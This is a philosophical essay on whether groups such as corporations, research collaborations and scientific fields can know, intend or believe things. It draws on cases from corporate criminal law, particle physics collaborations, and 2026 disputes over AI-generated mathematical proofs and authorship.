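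The second step happened about 150,000 years ago, when groups had grown too large for all their members to know one another. People began to coordinate with strangers through conventions that everyone in a culture knew and expected others to know. Tomasello calls this collective intentionality. He sometimes speaks of a "we" or a plural agent, but Spiegel reads these phrases as shorthand for what individuals want, know and expect of one another.

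Spiegel proposes to model how a group forms a shared norm as a function from individual intentions to that norm. If some members want to hunt hares and others antelopes, and they can't do both, they need a rule for choosing, often some form of majority rule. They need not agree on the animal, but Spiegel thinks they must all at least want to belong to the group. List and Pettit use the same mathematics. Their theorem shows that attractive rules can fail, and they conclude that a rational group must form attitudes of its own. Spiegel would say that in such cases the attempt to form a group view has failed, or that members can relax the conditions on the rule until they get a result most of them accept. Spiegel argues that saying the group's attitudes supervene on the members' only redescribes the step from votes to result and doesn't show that anything new exists.

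Spiegel is right on that last point, since supervenience is compatible with the upper level being nothing more than a calculation. The contrast with Tomasello is less decisive, because his evidence concerns children, apes and small bands of hunters, where those who decide are also those who act. List and Pettit would agree that such cases are joint action. A carmaker, by contrast, has employees who didn't choose its goals and may not care about them. An army of conscripts can carry out a plan even though it probably lacks the unanimous wish to belong that Spiegel sets as a minimum.

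Spiegel also compares talk of group agents to thermodynamics. Thermodynamics describes a gas by its temperature and pressure, and physicists can reduce that description to the statistics of the gas's particles. Spiegel thinks a similar reduction doesn't seem ruled out in principle for groups, if AI-assisted research increasingly describes their behaviour in terms of individuals. But physicists who reduced temperature to the motion of particles didn't conclude that temperature doesn't exist. Likewise, if a carmaker's goals turned out to be patterns in what its managers do, we would have learned what those goals are. To conclude from the reduction that the goals don't exist, Spiegel would have to show that the patterns are absent or too loose to count as goals.

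### Pettit on three kinds of fiction

In *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, Pettit (2014) distinguishes three versions of the view that group agents are fictions and rejects all three.

Some think that saying a company wants something is a metaphor, like calling the sea angry. But by Pettit's definition, an organisation that represents its situation, has goals and acts on them is an agent as literally as the robot with the bottles is. This is a good answer to anyone who accepts the definition. Ludwig's analysis partly supports it, because on that analysis "the company signed the contract" is literally true. Searle's followers will say that Pettit has changed the meaning of "wants", and he can't refute them merely by repeating the definition.

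Others think that the agency belongs to a particular person or set of people, and that the group's name is just a convenient way to refer to them. Pettit grants something like this for a firm that simply obeys its owner. For other groups, he can point to premise-based decisions. The 2011 book, in a passage that Spiegel quotes, notes that under this procedure the members' views on the conclusion are neither sufficient nor necessary to fix the group's view. So when we say that the workers' company favours giving up the pay rise, we can't be reporting some worker's view, because none of them favours giving it up. This defeats the idea that the group's view is really that of some person within it, but it doesn't refute Ludwig, who spreads the agency over many people in different roles and never says that one of them must hold the group's opinion.

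The remaining camp holds that social science could do without group agents. Pettit replies that we lose sight of real patterns if, as the 2011 book puts it, "we keep our gaze fixed at the individual level". The book argues for this on the grounds that a group's behavior is difficult to predict from facts about its members. This is his weakest reply, because the difficulty might be due to our own limitations. *What Is the Foundation of Pettit's Non-redundant Realism About Group Agents?*, a chapter in a volume on his work, concludes that he lacks a convincing argument against his critics. Moen argues that once members vote strategically, ascribing agency to a group does not help us predict its behavior at all. Pettit needs a case in which someone who knew everything relevant about the members would still miss something about the group.

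### What a translation might lose

Individualists can translate claims about groups into claims about their members better than critics sometimes assume. In Ludwig's style, "the carmaker believes that its brakes are faulty" becomes "whoever sits on the safety committee has recorded a finding under the rules that the brakes are faulty, and whoever works in the other departments accepts such findings as a basis for action". The translation refers to roles rather than particular people, so we can use it to predict a recall even if the whole staff changes next month. List and Pettit can't object to its use of rules, because they too count a group's procedures among the facts about members on which the group's attitudes depend.

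Translating statements about groups into statements about their members is more likely to lose something when the statements are general and cover many groups. Suppose that carmakers that expect petrol prices to rise tend to discount their large vehicles. In a family firm, one family member may hold the expectation. In a listed company it may come from a forecasting department, and in a state enterprise from a ministry's five-year plan. The individualist can write a separate translation for each, but the list won't cover a carmaker with a different structure, such as a cooperative that picks its directors by lot. We can use the group-level statement to predict what the cooperative will do without first working out a new translation.

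If the individualist can predict as well from the cooperative's rules and what its members think, then talk of the company's expectations only saves time. She would also have to explain why firms organised so differently respond alike, perhaps by pointing to managers' similar training or to competition that ruins firms that don't discount. Her translation would leave out a truth about groups if she knew all of this and still predicted worse, or if she could give only a separate explanation for each firm where the group-level statement gave one correct explanation for all of them.

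## Whether corporations know and intend things that no employee does

Many crimes require that the defendant knew or intended something. When a company is on trial for such a crime, the court has to decide what the company knew, even if philosophers disagree about whether a company can know anything. Judges in the United States and Britain have used several rules, which lead to different conclusions when each employee knows only some of the relevant facts.

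### Three employees and one fact

Suppose it is a crime for a carmaker to sell a car it knows is dangerous. Ines, who tests materials, knows that a certain rubber seal cracks in severe cold and makes the brakes fail. Omar in purchasing knows that the supplier switched to this seal in March. Lena in sales knows that the cars built since March are going to the north of Norway. None of them knows what the others know, and the directors know none of it. The company sells the cars, and in January somebody dies when the brakes fail on one of them.

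A court could apply any of three rules:

- Directing mind: the company knows what the few people who control it know.
- Any employee: the company knows whatever at least one employee has learned on the job.
- Sum: the company knows everything that its employees know between them.

Only the sum rule implies that the carmaker knew it was selling dangerous cars. If Omar and Lena had told Ines what they knew, the any-employee rule would imply it too. If Ines had then warned the managing director, all three rules would imply it.

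An individualist can accept the directing-mind and any-employee rules, because under both a company knows something only if some person does. List and Pettit's theory doesn't support the sum rule, even though the rule sounds like one for believers in group minds. In their theory, a belief has to help guide what the agent does, and at the carmaker nothing brings the three pieces of information together, so they can't guide anything. If a database had combined the test result, the parts list and the order book and automatically stopped the shipment, the carmaker would have had something that works like a belief that the cars were dangerous, perhaps before anyone had looked at a screen. The sum rule treats the carmaker with the database and the one without it the same, because their employees know the same things.

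The sum rule also sets a harsher standard for companies than we usually apply to people. If Ines had learned all three facts herself but never connected them, we would say she should have realised the cars were dangerous, not that she knew. A court that adds up the employees' facts treats the company as if it had also drawn the conclusion.

### The Bank of New England

The best-known American decision on the sum rule is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000 to the government. Between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer named James McDonough made 31 such withdrawals at one branch. Each time he gave a teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received all the cash at once. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena. At trial,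 the bank was convicted on 31 counts, and McDonough and two former head tellers were acquitted.

The trial judge had told the jurors that the bank knew whatever any employee knew through work. She added that its knowledge was "the totality of what all of the employees know". So if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew the whole requirement. The bank objected that jurors could then convict it merely for poor internal communications. The First Circuit approved the instruction because large companies divide up knowledge as they divide up work, and it held that they shouldn't escape liability just because no single employee knew everything.

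The case is a weaker precedent than it seems, because there was evidence that a single employee knew all the relevant facts. A former teller testified that one of the head tellers, Patricia Murphy, knew that the withdrawals had to be reported and once deliberately did not file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". A bank auditor had also discussed the reporting duty with both head tellers. Jurors who believed this evidence could have reached the same verdict on the bank's knowledge under the any-employee rule.

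The crime also required wilfulness. The jurors had to find either that some employee had wilfully failed to file a report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. The judge did not let them add up different employees' intentions. To judge the bank's indifference, they were to consider how it informed its staff of the law, whether it checked that they complied, and how it carried out its own policies. List and Pettit would look for much the same evidence, because it concerns how the bank worked as an organisation.

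Later American courts have been wary of the sum rule, especially in fraud cases. In a 2004 securities case against INSpire Insurance Solutions, the Fifth Circuit considered the state of mind of the officials responsible for a false statement rather than the pooled knowledge of all employees. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit set aside a verdict against the contractor Science Applications International Corporation under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. The trial judge had let jurors combine what different employees knew, so they could have held the company liable even if no employee knew that a claim was false.

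### The Herald of Free Enterprise

British courts first looked for a company's knowledge and intentions in its directing mind, the person who controls it. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass*, Lord Reid held that such a person acts as the company, not merely on its behalf, because "his mind is the mind of the company". Lawyers call this the identification doctrine.

The doctrine became notorious after the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open on the night of 6 March 1987. Water rushed in and the ship capsized within two minutes, killing 192 people according to the Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*. A judicial inquiry severely criticised the operating company and found that no single person there had been responsible for safety.

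In 1989 prosecutors charged the company, by then called P&O European Ferries, and seven individuals. The company's lawyers argued that only a human being can commit manslaughter but, according to the Central Criminal Court's *P&O European Ferries (Dover) Ltd* (1991), accepted that there was no conceptual difficulty in attributing a criminal state of mind to a corporation. The judge let the case go ahead, but during the trial directed the jury to acquit the company and the five most senior defendants. The Law Commission's *Legislating the Criminal Code* (1996), a report by the official body that recommends reforms of English law, explains that the company could be guilty only if someone senior enough to embody it was personally guilty of manslaughter, and that there was too little evidence against any such person. Prosecutors then dropped the charges against the other two defendants, the chief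 officer and an assistant bosun.

The Law Commission knew of only four manslaughter prosecutions of companies in the history of English law. One had succeeded, against a one-man company. For anyone who believes in group agents, this is the wrong way round, because a firm whose owner decides everything is the least likely to be an agent distinct from its members. Companies that spread decisions across many departments are better candidates for group agency, but they were very hard to convict. Critics pointed out that this gave unscrupulous managers a reason to decentralise responsibility for safety.

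Judges refused to change the doctrine themselves. In September 1997 a high-speed train hit a freight train at Southall in London, killing seven passengers. The driver was alone in the cab, and two devices that could have prevented the train from passing a red signal were switched off. The train company pleaded guilty to a safety offence, and the judge fined it £1.5 million for "a serious fault of senior management". The manslaughter charges failed because prosecutors had not identified a guilty person who embodied the company. In *Attorney General's Reference No 2 of 1999* (2000), the Court of Appeal confirmed that prosecutors had to identify such a person. It rejected a suggestion by counsel for the Attorney General to add together several managers' minor failures until they amounted to gross negligence, and left any change to Parliament.

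Parliament responded with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. An organisation is now guilty if the way it runs its activities causes a death through a gross breach of its duty of care, and its senior managers' part in running them was a substantial element in the breach. Prosecutors no longer have to find one person who is guilty of manslaughter. Jurors may also consider whether attitudes and accepted practices within the organisation encouraged the failure. The new offence fits the ferry company far better than the old one, because the inquiry mainly criticised how the company was run.

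### Senior managers after 2026

Britain's more recent reforms still require a guilty person, but the crimes of many more people now count as the company's. In 2023 Parliament made companies liable for economic crimes committed by their senior managers. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extends this liability to all criminal offences (Hargreaves 2026, *Section 250*). The section came into force on 29 June 2026.

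A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in managing the organisation's activities or in deciding how to manage them. Whether someone qualifies depends on their actual influence on decisions rather than their job title, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026). If a senior manager commits a crime while acting within their actual or apparent authority, the company commits it too. Prosecutors need not show that the company authorised the crime or knew about it. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, they can still use the directing-mind rule instead. Early cases are likely to depend on who counts as a senior manager and what authority that person had, according to Chambers' *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

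Section 250 makes no difference to the case of Ines, Omar and Lena, since none of them has committed a crime. But if the carmaker's head of testing had learned all three facts and released the cars anyway, the company would probably be guilty even though no director knew any of those facts.

This differs greatly from Peter French's theory, under which an act is the company's own only if it follows the company's procedures and fits its policies. A senior manager can now make a company guilty through an act that breaks its policies, and Hargreaves points out that having reasonable procedures to prevent the crime is no defence. Osborne Clarke adds that a company can be liable even when it is the victim of its own senior manager's offence. If a finance director defrauds the company, it would be strange to say that the company intended to be defrauded. Section 250 makes more sense as a way to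 get companies to watch their senior people than as an account of what companies intend.

### Responsibility gaps

Philosophers discuss the *Herald* disaster as an example of a responsibility gap, in which an organisation does serious harm and nobody seems to bear the blame. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, offers a definition. He calls something a merely minimal agent if it can form beliefs, decide and act, but can't be responsible for its actions. There is a gap, in his sense, exactly when three conditions hold:

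1. something of this kind has acted;
2. nobody is responsible for what it did;
3. a human being who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

Suppose the ferry company was a merely minimal agent, and no individual was responsible for its running ferries without checking their doors. A person who ran a ferry that way would be responsible, so there is a gap in responsibility. A flood that killed as many people would leave no gap, because floods are not agents. An individualist can say that the ferry company is not an agent either, so the disaster leaves no gap and is the terrible result of many people's small faults.

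The definition is also too broad. If a dog bites a child and no one is to blame, all three conditions may hold. Himmelreich acknowledges this problem with animals. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept is defective and should be replaced by two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, argues that companies are responsible because they can meet the conditions we apply to people. Anyone fit to be held responsible must be able to make judgments about right and wrong and be guided by them, have the relevant information or reasonable access to it, and have enough freedom and control to choose. List rejects the argument that companies must be responsible because gaps in responsibility are unacceptable. He thinks it may be an unfortunate fact about morality that there is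 too little blame to assign for some harms.

A company might meet the first condition by having a committee that can stop a sale on ethical grounds. The condition about information lets List blame the carmaker without claiming that it knew the cars were dangerous. A single meeting between Ines, Omar and Lena would have revealed the danger, so the company had reasonable access to the information. Control requires that the company could have acted otherwise and that its own attitudes, not an accident, made the difference to what it did. List thinks regulators could refuse to license a company in a high-stakes business unless it is organised to meet these conditions. If the ferry company didn't meet them, it should not have been running ferries.

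List also argues that we can't always divide a group's responsibility among its members. A group that derives its decisions from majority votes on premises may do something that no member voted for or wanted, as the workers' company did when it gave up the pay rise. This differs from a case where a board approves a reckless plan by nine votes to two. No single director's vote made a difference there, but we can still blame the nine, for example because each vote was a necessary part of some set of votes that was enough for approval.

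An individualist can reply that the members are responsible for choosing such a procedure and going along with it. List agrees that people can bear responsibility for designing an organisation, authorising its acts or carrying them out. He denies only that their shares must add up to the organisation's responsibility. But it isn't clear that responsibility comes in amounts that add up. If two burglars rob a house together, each may be fully responsible for the robbery without doubling the total blame.

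Another way to shrink the gap is to examine what the people in charge could control. Himmelreich argues that a military commander who can't control which targets an autonomous weapon hits may still control the risk that it hits the wrong ones. On his account, people control an outcome if they could give an order such that, across relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if they gave it and not otherwise. The directors of the ferry company could not control whether the doors were shut on a given night. But suppose that ships would have sailed safely if the directors had ordered crews to report the doors shut before leaving, and would have remained at risk otherwise. Then the directors controlled the risk, and we can hold them responsible for it even if we hesitate to hold them responsible for the 192 deaths.

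The philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, whom List names as opponents, deny that robots or group agents can be morally responsible. Their 2019 argument draws on the philosopher Alfred Mele, who thinks autonomy depends partly on how agents acquired their values. If someone implants values in you in a way that bypasses your ability to assess them, you are not autonomous when you act on them, however well you reason. Engineers give robots their goals in this way, and founders and owners arguably do the same to companies.

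List compares the designers of an artificial agent to parents, who shape their children greatly but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults. The comparison fits companies less well, because adults can revise the values they grew up with and their parents can't reset them, whereas a majority shareholder may be able to change a company's goals at the next meeting. Hakli and Mäkelä's argument is therefore strong against blaming a subsidiary whose parent company dictates its goals, but weaker against blaming an old company with thousands of small shareholders that has revised its goals many times through its own procedures.

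### Real attitudes or useful incentives

When a court finds that a company knew something, the court may be identifying a real attitude of the company. The finding may instead be a way to give managers an incentive to share information and owners an incentive to choose managers carefully. If so, such findings are no more evidence of a group mind than legal personhood is.

Lord Hoffmann came close to the second reading in *Meridian*, a 1995 Privy Council case from New Zealand that the Court of Appeal discusses. An investment company's chief investment officer had bought a large block of shares without the board's knowledge, and the company had failed to disclose the purchase as the law required. Lord Hoffmann held that whether the company knew about the purchase was a question of "construction rather than metaphysics". Judges had to work out whose knowledge counted as the company's under the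 statute. He held that the officer's did, because the statute was meant to make such purchases public immediately.

Judges have to decide which part of a company counts as its mind, and they decide differently for different offences. The same carmaker might therefore know about the seals under one statute but not under another, on exactly the same evidence. This is hard to explain if judges are trying to detect a single fact about the carmaker. Statutes also vary in what they require of human defendants, since some crimes require knowledge and others only carelessness, but no statute has to specify which part of a person counts as the person's mind.

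Other parts of the law seem closer to tracking facts about the organisation itself. Jurors who assess a bank's flagrant indifference, or a ferry company's accepted practices, have to examine how the organisation works. Whether the law tracks such facts may therefore differ from rule to rule, and several kinds of evidence could help to settle it.

One test is how courts treat companies that are organised differently but whose employees know the same things. Courts that track group attitudes should distinguish the carmaker with the database from the one where nobody connected the facts, whereas courts that apply the sum rule would treat the two alike.

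We could also check whether the offences continue after the people involved leave. If a company keeps breaking the same law under new managers, its procedures or habits probably explain the offences better than any one person's intentions do, and a court that blamed the company was responding to a real feature of it. If the offences stop when one manager leaves, the court may just have been blaming the company for that manager's crime.

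If the sum rule failed, lawmakers' reactions would also help show why they had supported it. Suppose the rule discouraged companies from collecting safety data, because every test result could later count against them. Lawmakers who supported the rule only for its incentives would have a strong reason to drop it. Those who thought it described what companies really know might want to change the penalties, but would have no reason to say that companies know less.

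Clear evidence of tracking would show that a company's habits matter to what it does, and that a court would miss them if it looked only for a guilty person. But it would not refute the individualist, who can describe those habits as what people in certain roles do and accept. The carmaker's three employees never shared what they knew, but that alone would not show a habit of ignoring danger. If a sensible firm would have brought them together, the court could still convict the company of carelessness without pretending that the company knew.

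## Whether research collaborations and scientific fields hold beliefs

Each of the carmaker's three employees knew one fact about the seals, and nothing in the company brought the facts together. Particle physicists have spent decades learning how to combine what different people know. In an experiment at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, one team looks after the magnets, another writes the software that reconstructs particle tracks, and a third works out how often ordinary collisions would mimic the signal of a new particle. Their paper may list three thousand names. If any group knows things that none of its members know, a group like this one probably does.

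Scientific groups are organised in very different ways, but everyday talk obscures this. In an ordinary laboratory, perhaps a dozen people work under one professor. "ATLAS has found the Higgs boson" is about a collaboration at CERN with elected officers and written rules for approving papers. "The IPCC has concluded that humans are warming the climate" is about the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which does no research of its own and assesses what others have published. "Climate scientists think that humans are warming the climate" is about a field, which has no membership list and no procedure for deciding anything. List treats the climate scientists' belief as an aggregate attitude, meaning only a summary of what individuals think, but Margaret Gilbert argues that even a whole scientific community can hold a belief of its own.

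### Joint commitment and scientific change

Gilbert holds that a group believes something when its members are jointly committed to believing it as a body. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, each person lets the others know, if only by staying silent, that she is ready to be committed along with them. Once everyone has done so, the commitment binds them all, and nobody can cancel it alone. The members don't have to believe the thing themselves, but they have to conduct their joint work as if it were true and present any disagreement as personal. If a member flatly contradicts the group's view while speaking as a member, the others have a right to rebuke her.

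All eight members of a laboratory, including the professor, might privately doubt the professor's best-known hypothesis but go along with it in meetings. They might also write papers, apply for grants and plan experiments as if it were right. If a group's beliefs were simply those most of its members privately held, this laboratory would doubt the hypothesis. On Gilbert's account, the laboratory believes the hypothesis, and this fits how the laboratory acts much better.

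In her 2000 essay *Collective Belief and Scientific Change*, Gilbert argues that such commitments slow science down. A researcher who has helped commit her community to a theory has a reason unrelated to the evidence to keep quiet about a doubt. If she speaks up, her colleagues may treat her as having broken the commitment. She may even stop pursuing the doubt, since she could not easily act on it. Newcomers and outsiders are freer to voice doubts because they never joined the commitment.

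This is believable for the laboratory of eight. It is harder to establish for a field, where a simpler explanation is that most specialists think the dissenter is wrong, and they referee her papers. If her colleagues merely think she is wrong, they should hardly care whether she says "personally, I doubt it" or "it is false". But if she is breaking a joint commitment, they should tolerate the first and resent the second.

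Gilbert's explanation also requires everyone in the field to have signalled that they are ready to be jointly committed. The philosopher Raimo Tuomela doubts that workers on IBM's assembly line have done this for the company's beliefs about its profits. Gilbert can answer that IBM's directors are jointly committed and that their belief counts as the company's by convention, but a scientific field has no directors who could play this role.

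### Belief or acceptance

The philosopher K. Brad Wray replies that Gilbert has described acceptance, not belief. An engineer who designs a bridge for twice the traffic she expects accepts the higher figure for the design without believing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four differences that Wray relies on. We can accept something without believing it, but not believe it without accepting it. We often accept something because of a goal. Belief is a disposition to feel that something is true. Belief is also involuntary, whereas we can decide to accept something. By Wray's standards, the laboratory of eight has accepted the hypothesis without believing it, because it chose to go along with the hypothesis, perhaps to keep its grants, and none of its members feels that the hypothesis is true.

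Tollefsen replies that our inability to believe at will is an empirical fact about human beings, which may not hold for groups. Gilbert objects that Wray and his allies assume that a group's belief must have every feature of a person's. Both replies are fair, and if we define a belief by what it does, as List does, the missing feeling doesn't matter either. In science, though, it matters whether the group's view follows the evidence. If a laboratory would defend its hypothesis until the grant ran out, whatever its experiments showed, then "acceptance" is the right word. A group that gives up a view when a measurement goes against it, even though its goals haven't changed and the retreat is embarrassing, has something much closer to a belief.

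The OPERA collaboration in Italy reported in 2011 that neutrinos from CERN had arrived about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. It asked other physicists to scrutinise the measurement, and the next year its own members traced the error largely to a badly connected optical cable. Until then, OPERA had held that it could not find a mistake, but it never held that neutrinos travel faster than light.

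In *Who Has Scientific Knowledge?* (2007), Wray argues that a research team can know something but that a field, or the scientific community as a whole, cannot. The members of a team depend on one another and organise themselves to reach a goal, and the team may adopt a view that differs from its members' own. Most philosophers think that knowing something requires believing it, so Wray seems to need a kind of knowledge that rests on acceptance rather than belief.

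Kristina Rolin objects that Wray's account is too restrictive, because specialists in a field may share a commitment to defend certain background assumptions when someone challenges them. But a climate scientist can defend the physics of carbon dioxide on her own, for her own reasons, and it isn't clear what a commitment by the whole field would add.

### The top quark paper

The philosopher Kent Staley has studied how the CDF collaboration, a team of some four hundred physicists who ran a detector at Fermilab near Chicago, settled on what to say in a 1994 paper on the top quark. The top quark was the only one of the six quarks not yet found. The team had found twelve collisions that looked like they had produced top quarks, when other processes should have produced about six such collisions. The chance that those processes alone would produce twelve or more was 0.26%.

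Staley's book *The Evidence for the Top Quark* (2004) describes how much the members disagreed. Some worried that colleagues had adjusted the criteria for selecting collisions after seeing which ones would qualify, which would have inflated the excess. Others were convinced that the quark was there. The collaboration first planned several short papers but then wrote a single long one, which discussed both the strengths and the weaknesses of the evidence. They called it "Evidence for Top Quark Production", which implies more than a search but less than a discovery. In it, they conceded that there were too few collisions to establish the quark firmly.

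The members agreed on a text that both a sceptic and an enthusiast could sign. This looks like a clear case of acceptance, because they chose the wording deliberately, they wanted to publish, and signing didn't require anyone to believe in the quark. But Staley argues in *Evidential Collaborations* (2007) that such practical considerations helped CDF weigh the evidence well. This makes sense, since a paper that needs hundreds of people's consent has to satisfy the harshest reader among them. The collaboration's position also changed with the data. In 1995, after recording many more collisions, CDF and its rival DØ both announced that they had observed the top quark. CDF's 1994 view, that there was evidence but no proof, may have been more cautious than many members' opinions and bolder than others', but it was a view about quarks, and CDF changed it for good reasons.

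The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina went further in *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), which draws on years of observation at CERN and in molecular biology laboratories. The biologists mostly had their own projects and benches, and the individual researcher remained the one who knew things. Knorr Cetina thought that in particle physics the experiment itself had largely taken over that role. In her view, physicists gave the experiment a sort of knowledge of itself by constantly reporting to one another on the state of each component. Some physicists had said similar things long before. Alan Thorndike of Brookhaven National Laboratory wrote in 1967 that the experimenter "is not one person, but a composite" (quoted in Michael Harris, *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, 2026).

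Talk within a collaboration consists of people telling things to other people, so it doesn't prove that the collaboration itself knows anything. But it does show that if a collaboration has beliefs, we should look for them in what its members have reported, checked and agreed to rely on.

### How ATLAS approves a result

At ATLAS today, a small team does an analysis and documents it in an internal note. The team usually fixes its criteria before it looks at the data where a signal would appear, so that nobody can adjust them towards a hoped-for answer, which was the worry at CDF. An editorial board of members from outside the team then questions the work. The draft goes to the entire collaboration, anyone may comment, and the team has to respond. The paper goes to a journal only after further approval, including by the collaboration's leadership. CMS, the other large general-purpose experiment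 at the same collider, follows a similar sequence with its own review committees.

The paper that verified the Higgs boson has only "ATLAS Collaboration" on the author line and lists nearly three thousand people at the end, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow points out in *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026). In 2015, ATLAS and CMS published a joint measurement of the boson's mass that listed more than five thousand people.

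These names are weak evidence of who believes the result. Harris takes several examples of authorship rules from the historian Peter Galison. In 1988, years before its new detector at Stanford had measured anything, a collaboration decided that all its physicists would be authors of every physics paper and that its engineers would be authors of the first one only. In 1994, DØ required authors to spend twelve hours a week on tasks for the experiment. Under rules like these, a name on a paper shows that the person belonged to the collaboration and worked for it. A physicist who spent the year calibrating one part of ATLAS may be an author of a paper she has not read.

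The collaboration has a much better claim to believing the result than most of its authors do. It has goals, such as measuring how the Higgs boson decays, that persist as students come and go. Its approved measurements guide what it does next, because later analyses use the measured Higgs mass as an input. Its spokesperson can announce a result or withdraw it, so the collaboration is also conversable in Pettit's sense. All three of List and Pettit's conditions seem to hold, whether or not anybody votes on premises.

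### When nobody can vouch for the whole

Authors are supposed to answer for what they publish. Quill Kukla, Eric Winsberg and Bryce Huebner have argued in several papers that in what they call radically collaborative research, there may be nobody who can. Their examples include drug trials spread over many hospitals and climate models that different groups have extended for decades. The contributors make countless small decisions, such as when a piece of code is good enough or which kind of error would be worse. These decisions reflect values as well as evidence, and people elsewhere in the project often can't reconstruct them. Each contributor can therefore defend only part of the work that the paper's conclusion depends on.

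Some publishers' rules still don't account for this problem. In *Quick clarification on authorship* (2026), Harris quotes the Association for Computing Machinery, which requires every author to be an identifiable human being who takes full responsibility for all the content, and doesn't permit collective authorship. Very few members of ATLAS could honestly accept that responsibility.

The group might still be able to vouch for the whole. At ATLAS, someone can usually answer a given question about the analysis, and the review helps find that person. But the review covers only the questions that reviewers think to ask, so it misses a choice that a programmer made fifteen years ago without realizing it was one. How well a collaboration can answer for its results therefore depends on what it has written down. A group whose climate model contains many generations of code is less able to do so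 than a group that has documented the choices in its experiment.

Haixin Dang argues in *Do Collaborators in Science Need to Agree?* (2019) that collaborators need not agree on the reasons for their conclusion. A group can be justified in asserting something while its members disagree about why it is true, as long as their disagreement is justified. Dang thinks this variety of reasons is valuable. One possible benefit is that the conclusion doesn't depend on a single method, which might fail.

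This fits badly with the premise-based procedure. Suppose three physicists each trust a different one of three signs of a new particle, any one of which would be enough to establish it. All three believe in the particle. If they vote on the signs, each sign loses by two votes to one, and the group has to conclude that there is no good evidence for the particle, even though every member believes in it. This is the reverse of the workers' pay decision. Whether the group should assert that the particle exists depends on why they disagree about the signs. Their agreement about the particle is impressive if each physicist knows one method especially well and is only cautious about the others, but not if each has overlooked a flaw that the other two can see, because then all three arguments are bad.

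### Who signs a proof by an AI model

In 2026, people argued publicly about who holds a result when AI companies published mathematical proofs that their models had found. *Quanta Magazine* reported on the dispute that November in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* In May, OpenAI disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how often points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, in a paper whose only listed author was "OpenAI". Anthropic soon announced a disproof of its own, and a reader of Fortnow's blog remarked that "Claude", the company's model, was now an author too.

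Many mathematicians reject both practices. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed and more than 4,400 people have signed, reserves credit and responsibility for humans. OpenAI released ten more results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. It takes responsibility for their correctness but says that naming human authors would misrepresent how the arguments came about, because its system generated them.

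When a company signs a paper, it implies that it holds the result, much as ATLAS holds its measurement of the Higgs boson's mass. Fortnow accepts the comparison but thinks that OpenAI, if it published in a journal, should list everyone who worked on the model and name at least one person to handle legal questions. The comparison is also weaker because ATLAS uses its measurements in further work, whereas little that OpenAI does as a company is likely to depend on a theorem about points in a plane. OpenAI stands by the theorem and would presumably withdraw it if someone found a mistake, which is enough for a commitment in Pettit's sense but only for a thin kind of belief.

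If the model signs the paper, this naturally implies that the model believes the result. The usual objection is that a model can't be morally responsible for its contributions. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Pennock 2026) argues on this ground that AI research agents don't qualify as authors. This is a good argument about authorship, but it doesn't settle who believes the theorem, because an agent can have beliefs without being responsible for them, as cats do. A better reason for doubt is that a model may not retain what it has proved. Unless someone supplies the paper or trains the model on it, the next run starts without the theorem, though the company still has the record.

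The rule that only people may sign a paper has an odd consequence when no person contributed the central idea. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, whom Harris quotes, imagines an AI system that reads the literature, solves problems it finds there and turns its solutions into proofs that a computer can check. Gowers sees nothing there that a human could take credit or responsibility for. Harris wants to reserve authorship for beings that intend to be authors, but he calls this a political choice that reason alone won't settle. He seems right, and so we can't use a rule about bylines to determine who believes what. A person can sign for a proof without ever having followed it, and can reasonably believe the theorem because a proof checker has accepted the proof.

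Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett report in *What does generative AI mean for science?* that in February 2026 four theoretical physicists who had relied heavily on ChatGPT 5.2 added an OpenAI employee to their paper as an author "on behalf of" the model. The employee's role resembles that of a proxy in Ludwig's account, such as a purchasing manager who signs for a carmaker. But someone has to authorise a proxy. OpenAI could have authorised its employee to sign for the company, though it is hard to see how ChatGPT could have authorised anyone.

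Mathematics avoids part of the problem that Kukla, Winsberg and Huebner describe, because a computer can check a formal proof from beginning to end, however many contributors it had. Nobody has a comparable checker for a climate model. OpenAI put roughly 10,000 agents to work on its solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, as Axios reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). No person could follow so many agents, but with a formal proof, people only have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant.

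### Laboratories, assessment bodies and fields

Among scientific groups, a collaboration with rules for approving its results has the strongest claim to both beliefs and goals. Many laboratories have a weaker claim because they resemble the firm whose sole owner uses it as an instrument. The professor chooses the problems, hires the staff and decides what goes into the papers, and the laboratory closes when she retires. Its goals are hers, and its members are helping her or acting jointly with her. A laboratory can become an agent if it develops ways of choosing projects and correcting its assumptions that would survive a new director. The laboratory of eight shares a working assumption, but that assumption hardly counts as a belief unless the laboratory's experiments could change it.

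The IPCC clearly has a goal, which is to assess the state of knowledge for governments, and elaborate procedures for reaching it. Scientists write the chapters. Delegates from the member governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, with authors present to keep it consistent with the chapters. It is less clear whether the panel believes its conclusions. It neither cuts emissions nor recommends policies, so its conclusions about warming guide little of what it does apart from writing later reports.

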